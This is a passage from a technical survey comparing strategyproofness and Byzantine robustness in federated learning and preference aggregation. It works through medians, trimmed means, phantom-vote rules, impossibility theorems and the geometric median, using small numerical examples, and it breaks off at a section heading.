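Raynal and Troncoso conclude that these rules are unsuitable for medicine and self-driving cars. Their standard is stricter than (f, κ)-robustness, which lets Byzantine reports influence the result as long as the result stays near the honest average, and their distance-based tests left out nearest-neighbour mixing. So they have not refuted the theorems about robust training, but they do show that a bound on distance may be of little use to a patient and that overall accuracy can hide a successful attack.

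### Robustness when the server may not see the reports

Researchers have also recently tried to combine robustness with privacy. The two conflict, because a server has to compare users' reports to spot attackers, while privacy requires revealing as little as possible about each report. Egger and Bitar (2025), in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, designed a protocol that applies nearest-neighbour mixing to encoded reports. It reveals to the server the distances between reports and between mixtures, and the final result, but no individual gradient. This requires a larger honest majority. If 10 users are Byzantine and up to 10 may pool what they see to spy on others, the protocol needs more than 40 users. Egger and Bitar also tested it on fine-tuning language models, using a method of estimating gradients that reduces the amount of data users have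 to send.

Another approach has each user add random noise to what they send, to protect their privacy. The noise makes honest reports look less alike, which again makes attackers harder to detect. Earlier proofs for this setting often assumed that gradients can't exceed a fixed size, which is false even for very simple training objectives. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and still proves that its method reduces the error to a bounded level with high probability. Even without privacy noise, the guarantee still allows an error that grows with the share of Byzantine users and with the differences between honest ones. The experiments used small networks and handwritten digits.

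## Can a learner have one property without the other?

A learner can have either property without the other, because the two definitions cover different users and compare the result with different things.

| | Strategyproofness | Byzantine robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Who may misreport | Any user who wants a result near their own ideal | Any user, for any reason or none |
| How many may do so | All of them, each acting alone | At most f, fewer than half, who may work together |
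| What they want | A result as close as possible to their preferred model | Anything, including the greatest possible damage |
| What the learner guarantees | No user gets a better result by misreporting | The error stays within a bound |
| Point of comparison | The result the same user would get by being honest | The average of the honest users' reports |
| What breaks the guarantee | Users with other aims, or users who coordinate their lies | More than f Byzantine users |

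The definitions make similar assumptions about how much a misreporting user knows. The strategic user in Farhadkhani and colleagues' model knows everyone else's data before choosing what to report, much like the Byzantine users in *ProDiGy*.

A learner can be strategyproof without being Byzantine-robust. Suppose a platform always sets its filter to 5, whatever users report. This rule is strategyproof because no lie changes the result. Saboteurs can't move the filter either, but the rule still fails (f, κ)-robustness, the definition of Byzantine robustness from the previous section, which compares the output with the honest users' average. If all the honest users want 9, their average is 9 and their variance is zero, so a robust rule has to return 9.

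### Four rules for the same five users

That rule is of little use, but there are less trivial examples. The next table applies four rules to the users who want 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. In the last column, the user who wants 9 is a saboteur and the other four are honest.

| Rule | Result if all are honest | Can a user gain by lying? | Results the saboteur can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | Yes | Any number |
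| Median | 5 | No | 3 to 5 |
| Lowest report | 2 | No | Any number up to 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 4.67 | Yes | 3.33 to 4.67 |

The mean has neither property and the median has both, as the earlier examples showed.

A platform might use the lowest report if it never wanted to filter more strictly than its most permissive user would like. If everyone reports honestly, the filter is set to 2. The user who wants 2 is satisfied. The other four want a higher setting, but they can't raise it because the report of 2 would still hold it down. Reporting less than 2 would move the setting further from their ideals. The same reasoning works for any set of reports, so the rule is strategyproof.

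However, one saboteur can push the result down without limit. If the user who wants 9 reports minus a million, the filter is set to minus a million. Reporting plus a million would not raise the result. Accepting only reports from 0 to 10 would limit the damage but not make the rule (f, κ)-robust. If the four honest users all wanted 9 and the saboteur reported 0, the rule would return 0, but the definition requires exactly 9.

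*Mechanism Design with Outliers and Predictions* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rule that always returns the report at a fixed rank, such as the lowest, second lowest or tenth lowest, is strategyproof whatever the rank. The choice of rank greatly affects robustness, however. With five users, a rule that returns the lowest report can't withstand any saboteurs, one that returns the second lowest can withstand one, and one that returns the third lowest, which is the median, can withstand two.

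Random dictatorship, described in *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021), is another example. The rule picks a user at random and adopts that user's report. A user's report matters only if the rule picks them, and then an honest report gets them exactly what they want. But if one of five users is a saboteur, that user has a one-in-five chance of choosing the result.

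The trimmed mean has the opposite strengths. It drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. Here is how a user can gain by lying to it:

1. If everyone is honest, the rule drops 2 and 9 and averages 3, 5 and 6, which gives 4.67.
2. The user who wants 6 reports 9 instead, so the reports are now 2, 3, 5, 9 and 9.
3. The rule drops the 2 and one of the 9s. It averages 3, 5 and 9, which gives 5.67.

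The result is now 0.33 away from what this user wants, down from 1.33. The user would gain nothing more from a bigger lie. If they report 1,000, the rule drops it and keeps the other user's 9, so the result is again 5.67.

The trimmed mean is also not α-strategyproof for any α. Suppose the user who wanted 6 now wants 5.5. Reporting honestly gives 4.5, but reporting 8.5 gives (3 + 5 + 8.5) / 3 = 5.5, exactly what the user wants.

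Yet with five users, one of them Byzantine, the trimmed mean is as robust as a rule can be. Its κ is exactly 1/3, and the previous section showed that no rule can have a lower κ in this setting. So even the best possible robustness doesn't make a rule strategyproof.

### Are the two properties "orthogonal"?

Farhadkhani and colleagues call strategyproofness an "orthogonal, complementary and equally important property" to Byzantine robustness. They are right about "orthogonal" if it means that neither property implies the other, since the four rules cover all four combinations of having or lacking each property.

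They consider strategic users, who pursue a goal, more common than users who behave arbitrarily or with the worst intentions. They also object that some robust rules erase outliers, which can amount to silencing minorities in a heated political debate.

The objection about outliers also applies to incentives, because a rule that discards unusual reports gives users a reason to make theirs look more typical. MultiKrum, one of the robust rules from the previous section, averages the reports that lie closest to their neighbours. If it keeps four of the five honest reports, it discards the 9 and returns the average of 2, 3, 5 and 6, which is 4. If the user who wants 9 reports 7 instead, MultiKrum keeps the 7, discards the 2 and returns 5.25. The more moderate report brings the result closer to 9, whereas under the mean this user would have had to exaggerate to do that.

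Deligkas and colleagues show that the difficulty extends beyond MultiKrum. They study a planner who chooses one point on a line and is judged only by the total distance from that point to all users except the z furthest away. Without strategic users, this would be easier than serving everyone, but a strategyproof rule can't simply ignore the users whom the best solution would leave out.

With 100 users, the best deterministic strategyproof rule is the median. If the planner may disregard 10 users, the median's total distance can be as much as 1.25 times the smallest possible. This worst-case ratio rises to 5 if the planner may disregard 40 users, and to 50 if the planner may disregard 49. With 50 or more, no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee any finite ratio. The ratio rises because the ideal solution can ignore more people, which a strategyproof rule can't do, not because the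 median gets worse.

Whether strategyproofness is "equally important" depends on who the users are. For hospitals that fully agree on what they want from a model, a faulty computer is a bigger problem than exaggeration, but exaggeration may be the bigger problem on a platform where people argue about what to remove. Farhadkhani and colleagues say only that strategic users are "arguably" the more common kind, and they don't measure how common they are.

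Researchers tend to study the two problems separately. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for example, distinguishes itself from earlier work on corrupted feedback in perspective ("strategic vs. adversarial") and techniques. It uses mechanism design, while the earlier work uses learning methods that tolerate corrupted samples.

### Doesn't robustness already cover strategic users?

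A good reply to Farhadkhani and colleagues is that strategic users are a special case of Byzantine users, since a Byzantine user may send anything, including what a strategic user would send. A robust learner therefore already limits the damage strategic users can do, as long as there are no more than f of them.

The definition of (f, κ)-robustness limits how far one user can move the result by lying. Let S be any n − f of the other users, with variance V. The result must be within √(κV) of the average of S, whatever the remaining users report. This holds whether the user lies or not, so lying can move the result by at most 2√(κV).

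For the user who wants 6, the other reports are 2, 3, 5 and 9, with a variance of about 7.19. The trimmed mean has a κ of 1/3, so no lie can move the result by more than about 3.1. This user can actually only move the result between 3.33 and 5.67, and lying can bring it at most 1 closer to 6 than an honest report would.

Without this protection, a strategic user can do as much harm as a saboteur. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proves that, in the worst case, a single strategic user can make one existing training method produce an almost arbitrarily bad model. The user does this by overstating a preference about a feature nobody cares about. If a platform has thousands of honest users and a few strategic ones, and cares only about the shared result, a robust rule may be enough.

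The reply fails when most users are strategic. Suppose all five are, and the platform uses the trimmed mean with reports limited to the range from 0 to 10. The exaggerated reports 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10, which are an equilibrium under the ordinary mean, are also an equilibrium here, so trimming has not made users more honest. The rule drops a 0 and a 10 and returns 5.

The robustness theorem still holds here. With f = 1, it guarantees that the result is close to the average of any four of the five reports. But four of the five are false, so every group of four contains at least three false reports, and the guarantee is of little use to a platform that wants to know what its users think.

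Robustness also doesn't ensure truthful reports when only one user is strategic. Under the trimmed mean, the user who wants 6 gains by reporting 9, and the false 9 stays in the platform's records. If the platform later counts how many users would accept a filter of 8 or more, it will find two instead of one. The bound on the original result doesn't apply to this count. A platform can disregard this problem if it deletes the reports after one use, but not if it reuses them for other purposes.

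The bound grows with the differences between users, because V does, so a robust rule leaves more room for manipulation when users disagree more. If the five users wanted 20, 30, 50, 60 and 90 on a larger scale, the user who wants 60 could gain 10 by reporting 90.

Disagreement also makes manipulation worthwhile. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) shows that users who care only about their own accuracy can gain by exaggerating if their data differ. In one example, four users train a model with a single parameter. Their ideal values are 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, and the user who wants 2 has a steeper error curve than the others. Averaging honest gradients leads to a value of 1.25.

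If the user who wants 0 triples every gradient they send, training settles at about 0.94 instead. This user's error falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while the error of the user who wants 2 rises from 3.69 to 5.39. An honest majority would help somewhat in such cases, but not if every user has unusual data in some respect and knows that exaggerating benefits them.

### Users whom strategyproofness doesn't cover

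Strategyproofness removes a user's reason to lie only if the user wants what the definition assumes. The saboteur who sends the lowest-report rule to minus a million is worse off by the definition's measure, since the filter ends up further from 9, but doesn't care about that measure if the goal is to wreck the filter.

A user can also fall outside the definition without being irrational or malicious. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies firms that train a model together and compete for the same customers. Each firm wants an accurate model for itself and inaccurate ones for its rivals. In a simple version, the firms pool estimates of an unknown number, and each firm's reward is its rivals' average squared error minus some multiple of its own squared error.

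Suppose five firms have estimates of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, and the true value is 5. The server averages the reports and sends the result to everyone. If the firm that estimated 9 reports 29, the server sends out 9. The firm knows that it added 20 to its report, so it subtracts 20 / 5 = 4 and gets the correct value of 5. Its rivals, if they trust the server, use 9 and have a squared error of 16, so the firm gains an advantage over all of them without losing any accuracy itself.

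Using the median wouldn't remove this motive. The firm whose own estimate is 5 could report 0 to move the median to 3, and then rely on its own estimate. The median is strategyproof for users who want the shared result to be near their ideal, but this firm wants the shared result to be wrong. The median's robustness does help, because it keeps the shared result between 3 and 6 whatever this firm reports.

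Dorner and colleagues find that when reports are averaged, rational firms often have a reason to distort theirs so much that learning together becomes useless. They change the incentives by charging firms for reports that look dishonest compared with what the others sent. These payments cancel out on average if everyone is honest. They say they aim to "prevent manipulation altogether" rather than withstand it.

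If it works, prevention has an advantage over robustness. Dorner and colleagues note that when a fixed share of users is Byzantine, even the best methods have an error that adding users doesn't remove. With their payment scheme, rational firms report honestly in equilibrium, and accuracy is close to what full cooperation would achieve. Treating every self-interested user as potentially Byzantine can therefore lose accuracy unnecessarily.

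But payments only influence users who care about them. They can't fix a broken sensor, and they may not deter a saboteur who is willing to lose money. Some payment schemes also need most users to be honest, because they judge each user by comparison with others. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026), for example, proves for a simple case with two possible labels that honest reporting is still in a user's interest as long as fewer than half of the users are malicious.

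### Why the same rules often help with both

Neither strategyproofness nor Byzantine robustness implies the other, but rules that limit each user's pull on the result tend to help with both. If the filter setting is a point on a line and every user pulls it towards their report, it settles where the pulls balance.

Under the mean, each user pulls the setting towards their report with a strength equal to the distance between them. If five users want 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, the setting is 5, where the upward pulls of 1 and 4 balance the downward pulls of 2 and 3. If the user who wants 9 reports 29 instead, their pull at 5 rises from 4 to 24, and the setting moves up to 9, which is what they wanted. A saboteur can use the same method to move the setting anywhere.

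Under the median, every user pulls on the result with a strength of 1, however far away their report is. Two users pull up and two pull down, so the result stays at 5. Reporting 29 instead of 9 doesn't strengthen the pull, so a strategic user gains nothing by exaggerating and a saboteur can't overpower the others.

Choosing the lowest report as the setting shows why limiting each user's pull isn't enough for robustness. The pulls under this rule also don't depend on distance, but they are stronger downwards than upwards. Suppose each user pulls down with a strength of 0.9 if their report is below the current setting, and up with a strength of 0.1 if it is above. At any setting above the lowest report, at least one user pulls down with 0.9, and the other four can pull up with a total of at most 0.4. The setting therefore falls to the lowest report. Users still gain nothing by exaggerating,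 but one saboteur can pull the setting down even if the other four users are honest.

The trimmed mean also shows that limited influence isn't enough for strategyproofness. The user who wants 6 can't push the result above 5.67. But between 2 and 9, every unit they add to their report raises the result by a third of a unit, so they can still gain by exaggerating, as they can under the mean.

When users report several numbers at once, each user's pull on the result has a direction as well as a strength. The geometric median gives every user a pull of the same strength, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that no minority of users can control it, even by working together. But a user can still gain by misreporting their numbers to slightly change the direction of their pull.

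Farhadkhani and colleagues designed a learner, Licchavi, that fits a model for each user as well as a shared one. It places a fixed limit on how strongly any user can pull each parameter of the shared model. They call this property critical for strategyproofness and add that it "also implies robustness". Strategyproofness and robustness may be orthogonal in theory, but Licchavi relies on the same limit for both. The limit isn't enough to guarantee strategyproofness, since they also prove that Licchavi is not α-strategyproof in general for any α.

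A little experimental evidence supports the overlap. Chakarov and colleagues trained models on handwriting, tweets and Shakespeare with three users, two honest and one who exaggerated their gradients. Exaggeration had a smaller effect when the server used the coordinate-wise median instead of the mean. The tests covered only three users and one simple kind of lie, so we can't tell from them how well the median would work on a large platform.

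A developer who chooses a rule for security may also get better incentives, depending on the rule. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) lists the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median among existing robust rules. Of these three, only the coordinate-wise median is strategyproof for users who want a result as close as possible to their ideal.

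## Which aggregation rules make honest reporting the best choice?

When each user reports a single number and wants the result to be close to the number they prefer, taking the median makes honest reporting the best choice. Other kinds of report are harder to handle, and if users can have any preferences over the results, hardly any rule is strategyproof.

### Voting without restrictions

Suppose seven users vote on which of three writing styles, A, B or C, a chatbot should use. The style with the most votes wins, and ties go to the earlier letter. Three users prefer A, three prefer B, and one prefers C, then B, then A. If everyone votes honestly, A and B tie, so A wins. If the user who prefers C votes for B instead, B wins, which this user likes better than A.

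Counting the votes differently doesn't solve the problem. Gibbard and Satterthwaite independently proved this in the 1970s for rules that meet three conditions:

- The rule returns one outcome and doesn't use chance.
- At least three different outcomes can win.
- Users may rank the outcomes in any order.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to deterministic rules under which at least three outcomes can win and users may rank the outcomes in any order. Any such rule that is strategyproof is a dictatorship, meaning that it always picks one particular user's favourite among the outcomes that can win, whatever the others report. With only two outcomes, majority voting is strategyproof without being a dictatorship, because voting for the outcome you like less can only help it win.

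The case of two users shows why the theorem holds. The first user's report leaves the second with a menu of outcomes they can still reach, and a strategyproof rule must give the second user their favourite from this menu. The rule must also return any possible outcome that both users rank first, since otherwise one of them could gain by switching to a report that produces it.

So if the first user's favourite is A, A is on the menu. Suppose B is also on it but C is not, and the first user prefers C to B. If the second user ranks C first and B second, the rule returns B. The first user can then get C by falsely ranking it first too. Similar arguments leave only two possible menus: A alone, which makes the first user the dictator, or every outcome, which makes the second user the dictator. Further steps show that the dictator doesn't change with the reports and extend the proof to more users.

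In 1977, Gibbard studied rules that use chance. He assumed that users compare lotteries by their expected benefit, and proved that every strategyproof rule is a lottery over rules in which either only one user's report affects the result or only two outcomes can ever win.

Suppose the rule must also return any outcome that all users rank first. This excludes rules with only two possible outcomes, because everyone might prefer a third. The only rule left is random dictatorship, which returns the first choice of one randomly chosen user and so can't choose a compromise that nobody ranks first. If half the users rank the styles A, C, B and the other half rank them B, C, A, it never chooses C, even though C is nobody's last choice.

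In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) notes that researchers have tried to get around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem with random rules and with rules that return several winners. These attempts have mostly led to stronger impossibility theorems. Assuming that users have only certain kinds of preferences has worked better.

### Medians and phantom votes

Single-peaked preferences violate the theorem's third condition. If a filter can be lax, moderate or strict, there are six ways to rank the settings, but only the four that don't put moderate last are single-peaked. With an odd number of users, this restriction prevents majority preferences from forming a cycle, such as lax over moderate, moderate over strict and strict over lax.

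The reasoning about the user who wanted a filter setting of 9 also proves that the median is strategyproof for any odd number of users. Let L and U be the two middle values of everyone else's reports, with L the lower. The remaining user can move the median anywhere from L to U, but not outside that range. If their ideal value is in the range, an honest report makes it the median. Otherwise, an honest report makes the median whichever of L and U is closer to their ideal, so lying can't get them a better result.

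Moulin's 1980 paper identified the other strategyproof rules. In these rules, the platform adds fixed votes of its own, known as phantoms, and takes the median of the phantoms and the users' reports. Moulin considered rules that ask users only for their ideal, treat all users alike, and are efficient, meaning that no other result would be better for some users and worse for none. With n users, the strategyproof rules of this kind are exactly the medians with n − 1 phantoms.

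The table shows how different phantoms affect the result for the five users who want filter settings of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Positions of the four phantoms | Result | How the rule behaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | 5 | Returns the ordinary median |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | Returns the lowest report |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | Stays at 4 unless all users want to move it the same way |
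| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | Matches the mean if every user reports 0 or 10 |

With the evenly spaced phantoms in the last row, honest reports produce the same result that the mean produces after users exaggerate. Under the mean, these five users exaggerated their reports to 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10, which gave a result of 5. The phantom rule returns 5 from their honest reports, and the two results match for any five ideals on the scale. For example, if three users want 0 and two want 9, exaggeration takes the mean to 4. The phantom rule also returns 4, whereas the ordinary median returns 0, so the two users who want 9 have no effect on the result.

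The platform has to set the phantoms' positions before it sees the reports, and those positions favour some results over others. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, 2026) gives an example with five users and two phantoms at 0. Reports of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 produce a result of 2. If every user lowers their report by 3, the result falls by only 2, to 0, because the phantoms don't move.

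A phantom also solves the problem of an even number of users. In the two-user example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues, the users want 0 and 1, and the user who wants 0 can report −1 to move the midpoint from 0.5 to 0. If the platform instead adds a phantom at 0.5 and takes the median of the three votes, honest reports still give 0.5, and reporting −1 changes nothing. The drawback is that when both users are on the same side of the phantom, the median is the vote of the user closer to it. Two users who want 0 and 0.2 now get 0.2 instead of 0.1.

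### Results with several coordinates

Most models have many parameters, so a user's preferred model is a vector, or list of numbers. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each number separately. Suppose each user wants the result to be as close as possible to their preferred model in straight-line distance. Given the other users' reports, a user can move the result only within an interval in each coordinate, and these intervals form a box. Honest reporting gives the point in the box nearest to the user's preferred model, so the rule is strategyproof.

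This proof can fail for users who care about combinations of coordinates. Suppose a user's ideal is (5, 5) and the other two users report (0, 0) and (3, 10). An honest report gives (3, 5). If the user mainly wants the two numbers to add up to 10, they can report (5, 7) and get (3, 7). Parameters in a neural network often interact, so a user who cares about how the model behaves may have reasons to lie that the theorem doesn't cover.

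Kim and Roush determined in 1984 which rules are strategyproof in the plane, where each report is a pair of numbers. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) states Kim and Roush's result for an odd number of users. The result covers rules that treat all users alike and are continuous, meaning that small changes in the reports cause only small changes in the result. Such a rule is strategyproof if and only if it is a coordinate-wise median with n + 1 phantom points, along some pair of perpendicular axes.

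The n + 1 phantoms outnumber the users, so they can determine the result regardless of what the users report. Peters and colleagues later showed that the rule has n − 1 phantoms if it must respect unanimous reports, and none if it must be efficient. The geometric median is efficient but isn't a coordinate-wise median, so it can't be strategyproof.

Border and Jordan had already studied any number of dimensions in 1983, but they allowed a wider range of preferences, so two users with the same ideal could disagree about which coordinate matters more. They proved that, under these preferences, a strategyproof rule that respects unanimity must split into separate one-dimensional rules with phantoms. Song (2026) cautions in *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* that theorems like this one hold only for the preferences they assume.

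If all users care only about straight-line distance, a rule has fewer kinds of lie to deter, so more rules might be strategyproof. These preferences also don't depend on the choice of axes, so a rule that mixed the coordinates might have been better.

Jia's theorem rules this out for a large class of rules with three or more users and any number of dimensions. Besides being strategyproof, the rules in this class meet four conditions:

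- They treat all users alike.
- If all users report the same vector, they return it.
- If all reports shift by the same amount in the same direction, so does the result.
- A single user can't move the result without limit while the other reports stay fixed.

Jia proves that every such rule uses one fixed set of perpendicular axes and returns the reported value at a fixed rank along each axis, never the lowest or the highest. With five users, for example, the rule might return the second-lowest value on one axis and the median on another. With three users, the rule must be the coordinate-wise median.

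The condition on shifts excludes phantoms at fixed positions. The condition on single users is a weak form of Byzantine robustness. It excludes the rule that outputs the lowest report, because one saboteur could make that output arbitrarily low. Jia leaves open which other rules are strategyproof when these two conditions are dropped.

The paper also extends a result about continuity from the plane to all dimensions. A strategyproof rule is continuous if and only if the set of results it can return is convex, meaning that the set contains the line segment between any two of its points. A strategyproof rule that respects unanimity can return every point, so its result can't jump when reports change slightly. Earlier theorems either assumed continuity or established it only in the plane.

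Jia's paper is a recent preprint. Jia discloses that ChatGPT helped with parts of the proofs and reports having reviewed all of them, but they have had far less scrutiny than the results from the 1980s.

### The dependence on axes

The coordinate-wise median can give a different result if the platform describes the same options differently. Suppose a filter has separate strictness settings for violence and spam, and three users want (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The median of each setting is 0, so the result is (0, 0).

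The platform could instead ask for the sum and difference of the two settings. The sums are 0, 4 and 4, with a median of 4. The differences are 0, 4 and −4, with a median of 0. The result is now (2, 2). Both versions are strategyproof, but the users' preferences don't determine which one the platform should use.

One remedy is to choose the axes at random. Song explains that the rule remains strategyproof because the choice doesn't depend on the reports and every possible set of axes gives a strategyproof rule. A designer then can't favour a result by picking the axes, but the same reports may give different results on different runs.

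### Results outside the range of the reports

With three or more dimensions, the coordinate-wise median can also be an outcome that every user dislikes. Suppose three users are dividing a budget among three projects, and each wants to spend all of it on a different one. They report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median for each project is 0, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0) and no project receives any money.

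This result is a distance of 1 from each user's ideal, whereas an even split would be only about 0.82 away, so all three users would prefer the even split. The medians can't be rescaled to add up to 1 because they are all 0, and in Puppe and Rollmann's experiment such rescaling made some lies beneficial to the people telling them.

Jia's theorem implies that the other rules in its class have the same problem. For three users in three dimensions, every such rule is a coordinate-wise median along some set of axes. If each user's ideal point is one unit from the origin along a different one of these axes, the rule chooses the origin, which all three users consider worse than the average of their ideal points.

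Since the shares of a budget must add up to 1, the platform could use axes that keep the total fixed. With three projects, two such axes are the difference between projects 1 and 2, and the share of project 3 compared with the other two. The result for the same three users is (½, ½, 0). The shares now add up to 1, but project 3 gets nothing because the axes treat it differently from the other two.

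With four projects, even this method can produce a budget that the platform can't carry out. The platform might compare projects 1 and 2 with 3 and 4, then 1 and 3 with 2 and 4, and finally 1 and 4 with 2 and 3. If three users want to spend everything on projects 2, 3 and 4 respectively, the medians of these comparisons give projects 2, 3 and 4 half the budget each and project 1 minus half, even though the shares add up to 1.

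### Extra distance to the users' ideals

The coordinate-wise median also doesn't always minimize the users' total distance from their ideals. Suppose three users want (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), and its distances to the three ideals add up to 5. For the point (0, 1), the total is about 4.47. The ratio of the two totals, about 1.12, is the worst possible for three users in the plane.

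Researchers measure this cost by the worst such ratio over all possible reports.

| Setting | Worst ratio to the smallest total distance |
|---|---|
| One dimension | 1 |
| Plane, 3 users | 1.12 |
| Plane, 5 users | 1.20 |
| Plane, 101 users | 1.40 |
| Plane, any number of users | 1.41 |
| Any number of dimensions and users | Less than 1.55 |

The ratios for odd numbers of users in the plane come from Goel and Hann-Caruthers, who proved that the exact value for n users is √2 × √(n² + 1) / (n + 1). The bound for all dimensions comes from *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in ℝᵈ* (Gravin and Jia, 2025). It lowered the best earlier bound from the square root of the number of dimensions, which would be 1,000 for a model with a million parameters, to √(6√3 − 8), or about 1.547. The paper also gives examples that come arbitrarily close to the new bound as the number of dimensions grows.

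Random axes reduce the worst expected ratio in the plane to 4/π, or about 1.27, a result that Song credits to Barak. This advantage disappears if the platform uses the square root of the sum of squared distances, which gives more weight to users far from the result. The worst ratio is then √2 with either fixed or random axes.

No deterministic strategyproof rule that treats all users alike can guarantee a lower total distance than the coordinate-wise median. Goel and Hann-Caruthers proved this for odd numbers of users in the plane, and Jia extends it to three or more users in any number of dimensions. Jia reduces every competitor to a rule that picks a report of fixed rank on each axis, then compares that rule with its mirror images. For example, reversing an axis turns the second-lowest report into the second-highest. The median lies inside the box whose corners are the mirrored results,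 so its total distance can't exceed that of the worst corner.

Treating users unequally can lower the worst ratio when there are few users. With four users in three or more dimensions, the coordinate-wise median has a worst ratio of at least 1.48. If the platform counts one chosen user's report twice, the worst ratio falls to about 1.41. Jia proves that this advantage disappears as the number of users grows.

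For a large platform, guaranteeing strategyproofness without using randomness adds up to about 55% to the total distance. That is a fairly small increase for a guarantee that covers every possible set of reports. Choosing the axes and avoiding useless results are probably bigger problems in practice, since a result can be close to optimal in total distance and still spend none of the budget.

### Why rankings are harder

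Sometimes users rank several items and the platform has to combine their rankings into one. Lederer assumes that each user wants the final ranking to disagree with their own on as few pairs of items as possible, a count called the Kemeny distance.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't settle this case, because users can't have arbitrary preferences over the final rankings. A user's own ranking determines how much they like every other ranking. Distance-based preferences made strategyproof rules possible for numbers and vectors, so they might have done the same for rankings.

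A majority vote on each pair of items, the equivalent of a coordinate-wise median, may not produce a ranking. If three users report ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. As with the budget, the platform then has to repair the result, and the repair can reward lying.

Lederer proves that no rule can be strategyproof, treat all users alike and respect unanimous comparisons if there are

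- five or more items and an even number of users, or
- exactly four items and a number of users divisible by four.

Respecting unanimous comparisons means that if every user ranks A above B, so does the final ranking. The theorem is narrower than the abstract, which describes the result as covering any case with at least four items. With four items and three or five users, Lederer found by computer that suitable rules exist. For five or more items and an odd number of users, the impossibility holds if the rule must also follow comparisons on which all users but one agree.

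Lederer proved the core case, with two users and five items, by computer. The two users' rankings can combine in 14,400 ways. A program translated the conditions into a logical formula with about 59 million clauses, and a solver found in less than a minute that no rule satisfies all the conditions. Shorter arguments extend the result to more items and users. A separate program, Isabelle, checked the whole proof.

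A second theorem, which Lederer proved by hand, concerns rules that follow the majority on every pair of items whenever the majority preferences form a ranking. With four or more items and nine or more users, no such rule is strategyproof, except possibly for 10, 12, 14 or 16 users, which the proof doesn't cover.

Both theorems apply to the Kemeny rule, a standard method that chooses the ranking with the smallest total Kemeny distance to the users' rankings. In Lederer's example, five users report ABCD, CDAB, DBAC, BCDA and ADCB, and the rule returns DABC, which disagrees with the fourth user's true ranking, BCDA, on four pairs. If that user reports CBDA instead, the rule returns CDAB, which disagrees with their true ranking on only three pairs.

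The gains can be much larger. Lederer counts the pairs of items that the final ranking puts in the order a user wants, then divides the count after the user's best lie by the count after an honest report. Ten items form 45 pairs, and the worst-case ratio under the Kemeny rule is between 35 and 45. Since the counts are whole numbers, a user in the worst case gets one pair in the desired order by reporting honestly and at least 35 by lying.

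Another rule orders items by the worst position any user gives them, and has a worst ratio of 8 for ten items. It makes large gains from lying less likely, but a single user can push an item down the final ranking by putting it last.

There are ways around the impossibility. With three or fewer items, the Kemeny rule is strategyproof if it breaks ties suitably. For more items, some strategyproof rules respect unanimous comparisons and have no dictator, but they don't treat all users alike. The Kemeny rule also meets a weaker standard for any number of items. A user can't misreport to obtain a ranking that lies on a direct path of swaps from the honest result to their own ranking, but they may obtain a closer ranking that isn't on such a path.

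## How much can one user gain by lying to the geometric median?

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to the users' reports. Researchers on Byzantine learning use it widely. Unlike the coordinate-wise median, it doesn't depend on the choice of axes and always lies within the region the reports enclose. For the three users who each wanted to spend the whole budget on a different project, it gives each project a third of the budget, while the coordinate-wise median gives every project nothing. The geometric median is also never further from the mean than the square root of the reports' variance.

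But with two or more coordinates, the geometric median isn't strategyproof. El-Mhamdi and colleagues found in a 2023 paper that the worst-case gain from lying has no limit. They also found that when there are many users, the gain usually stays below a number that depends on how the reports are spread out.

### Equal pulls

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the users' reports. Each user pulls it towards their report with a strength of 1, because a small step straight towards a report shortens the distance to it by the length of the step, however far away the report is. These pulls cancel at the geometric median, because no small step from there can shorten the total distance. If the geometric median is exactly at a user's report, that user's pull can have any direction and any strength up to 1.

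Because every user pulls with equal strength, no minority can take over the result, even by working together. Suppose 60 of 100 users are honest and 40 collude. Let R be the distance from the honest users' own geometric median to the furthest honest report. From far away, the honest reports all lie in roughly the same direction, so their pulls combine with little cancellation. At a distance of 2R, they pull back towards the honest median with a total strength of at least about 52. The colluders can pull with a strength of at most 40, so they can't move the result that far.

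With h honest users and m colluders, the result always stays within

R / √(1 − (m/h)²)

of the honest users' geometric median. For 100 users, this limit is 1.006R if 10 of them collude, 1.34R if 40 do, and 3.6R if 49 do. If half of them collude, there is no limit. The guarantee is weak when even one honest user has an extreme report, because R is then large.

### A lie that works

A user can change the direction of their pull by misreporting, even though they can't make it stronger. Suppose one user reports (0, 0) and another reports a point so far to the right that their pull always points right. A third user's ideal is (0, 3.46). The geometric median is where the three equal pulls cancel, which happens only if they point 120 degrees apart. If the third user reports honestly, the median is at (1, 1.73), 2 units from their ideal.

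If the third user reports (0, 5.20) instead, the result moves up to (1.5, 2.60), which is only 1.73 units from their ideal. Reporting a higher point would push the result past the best position. Honest reporting leaves the result about 1.15 times as far away as the best lie does. This factor approaches 2√3/3 as the second report moves further to the right.

### What one user can reach

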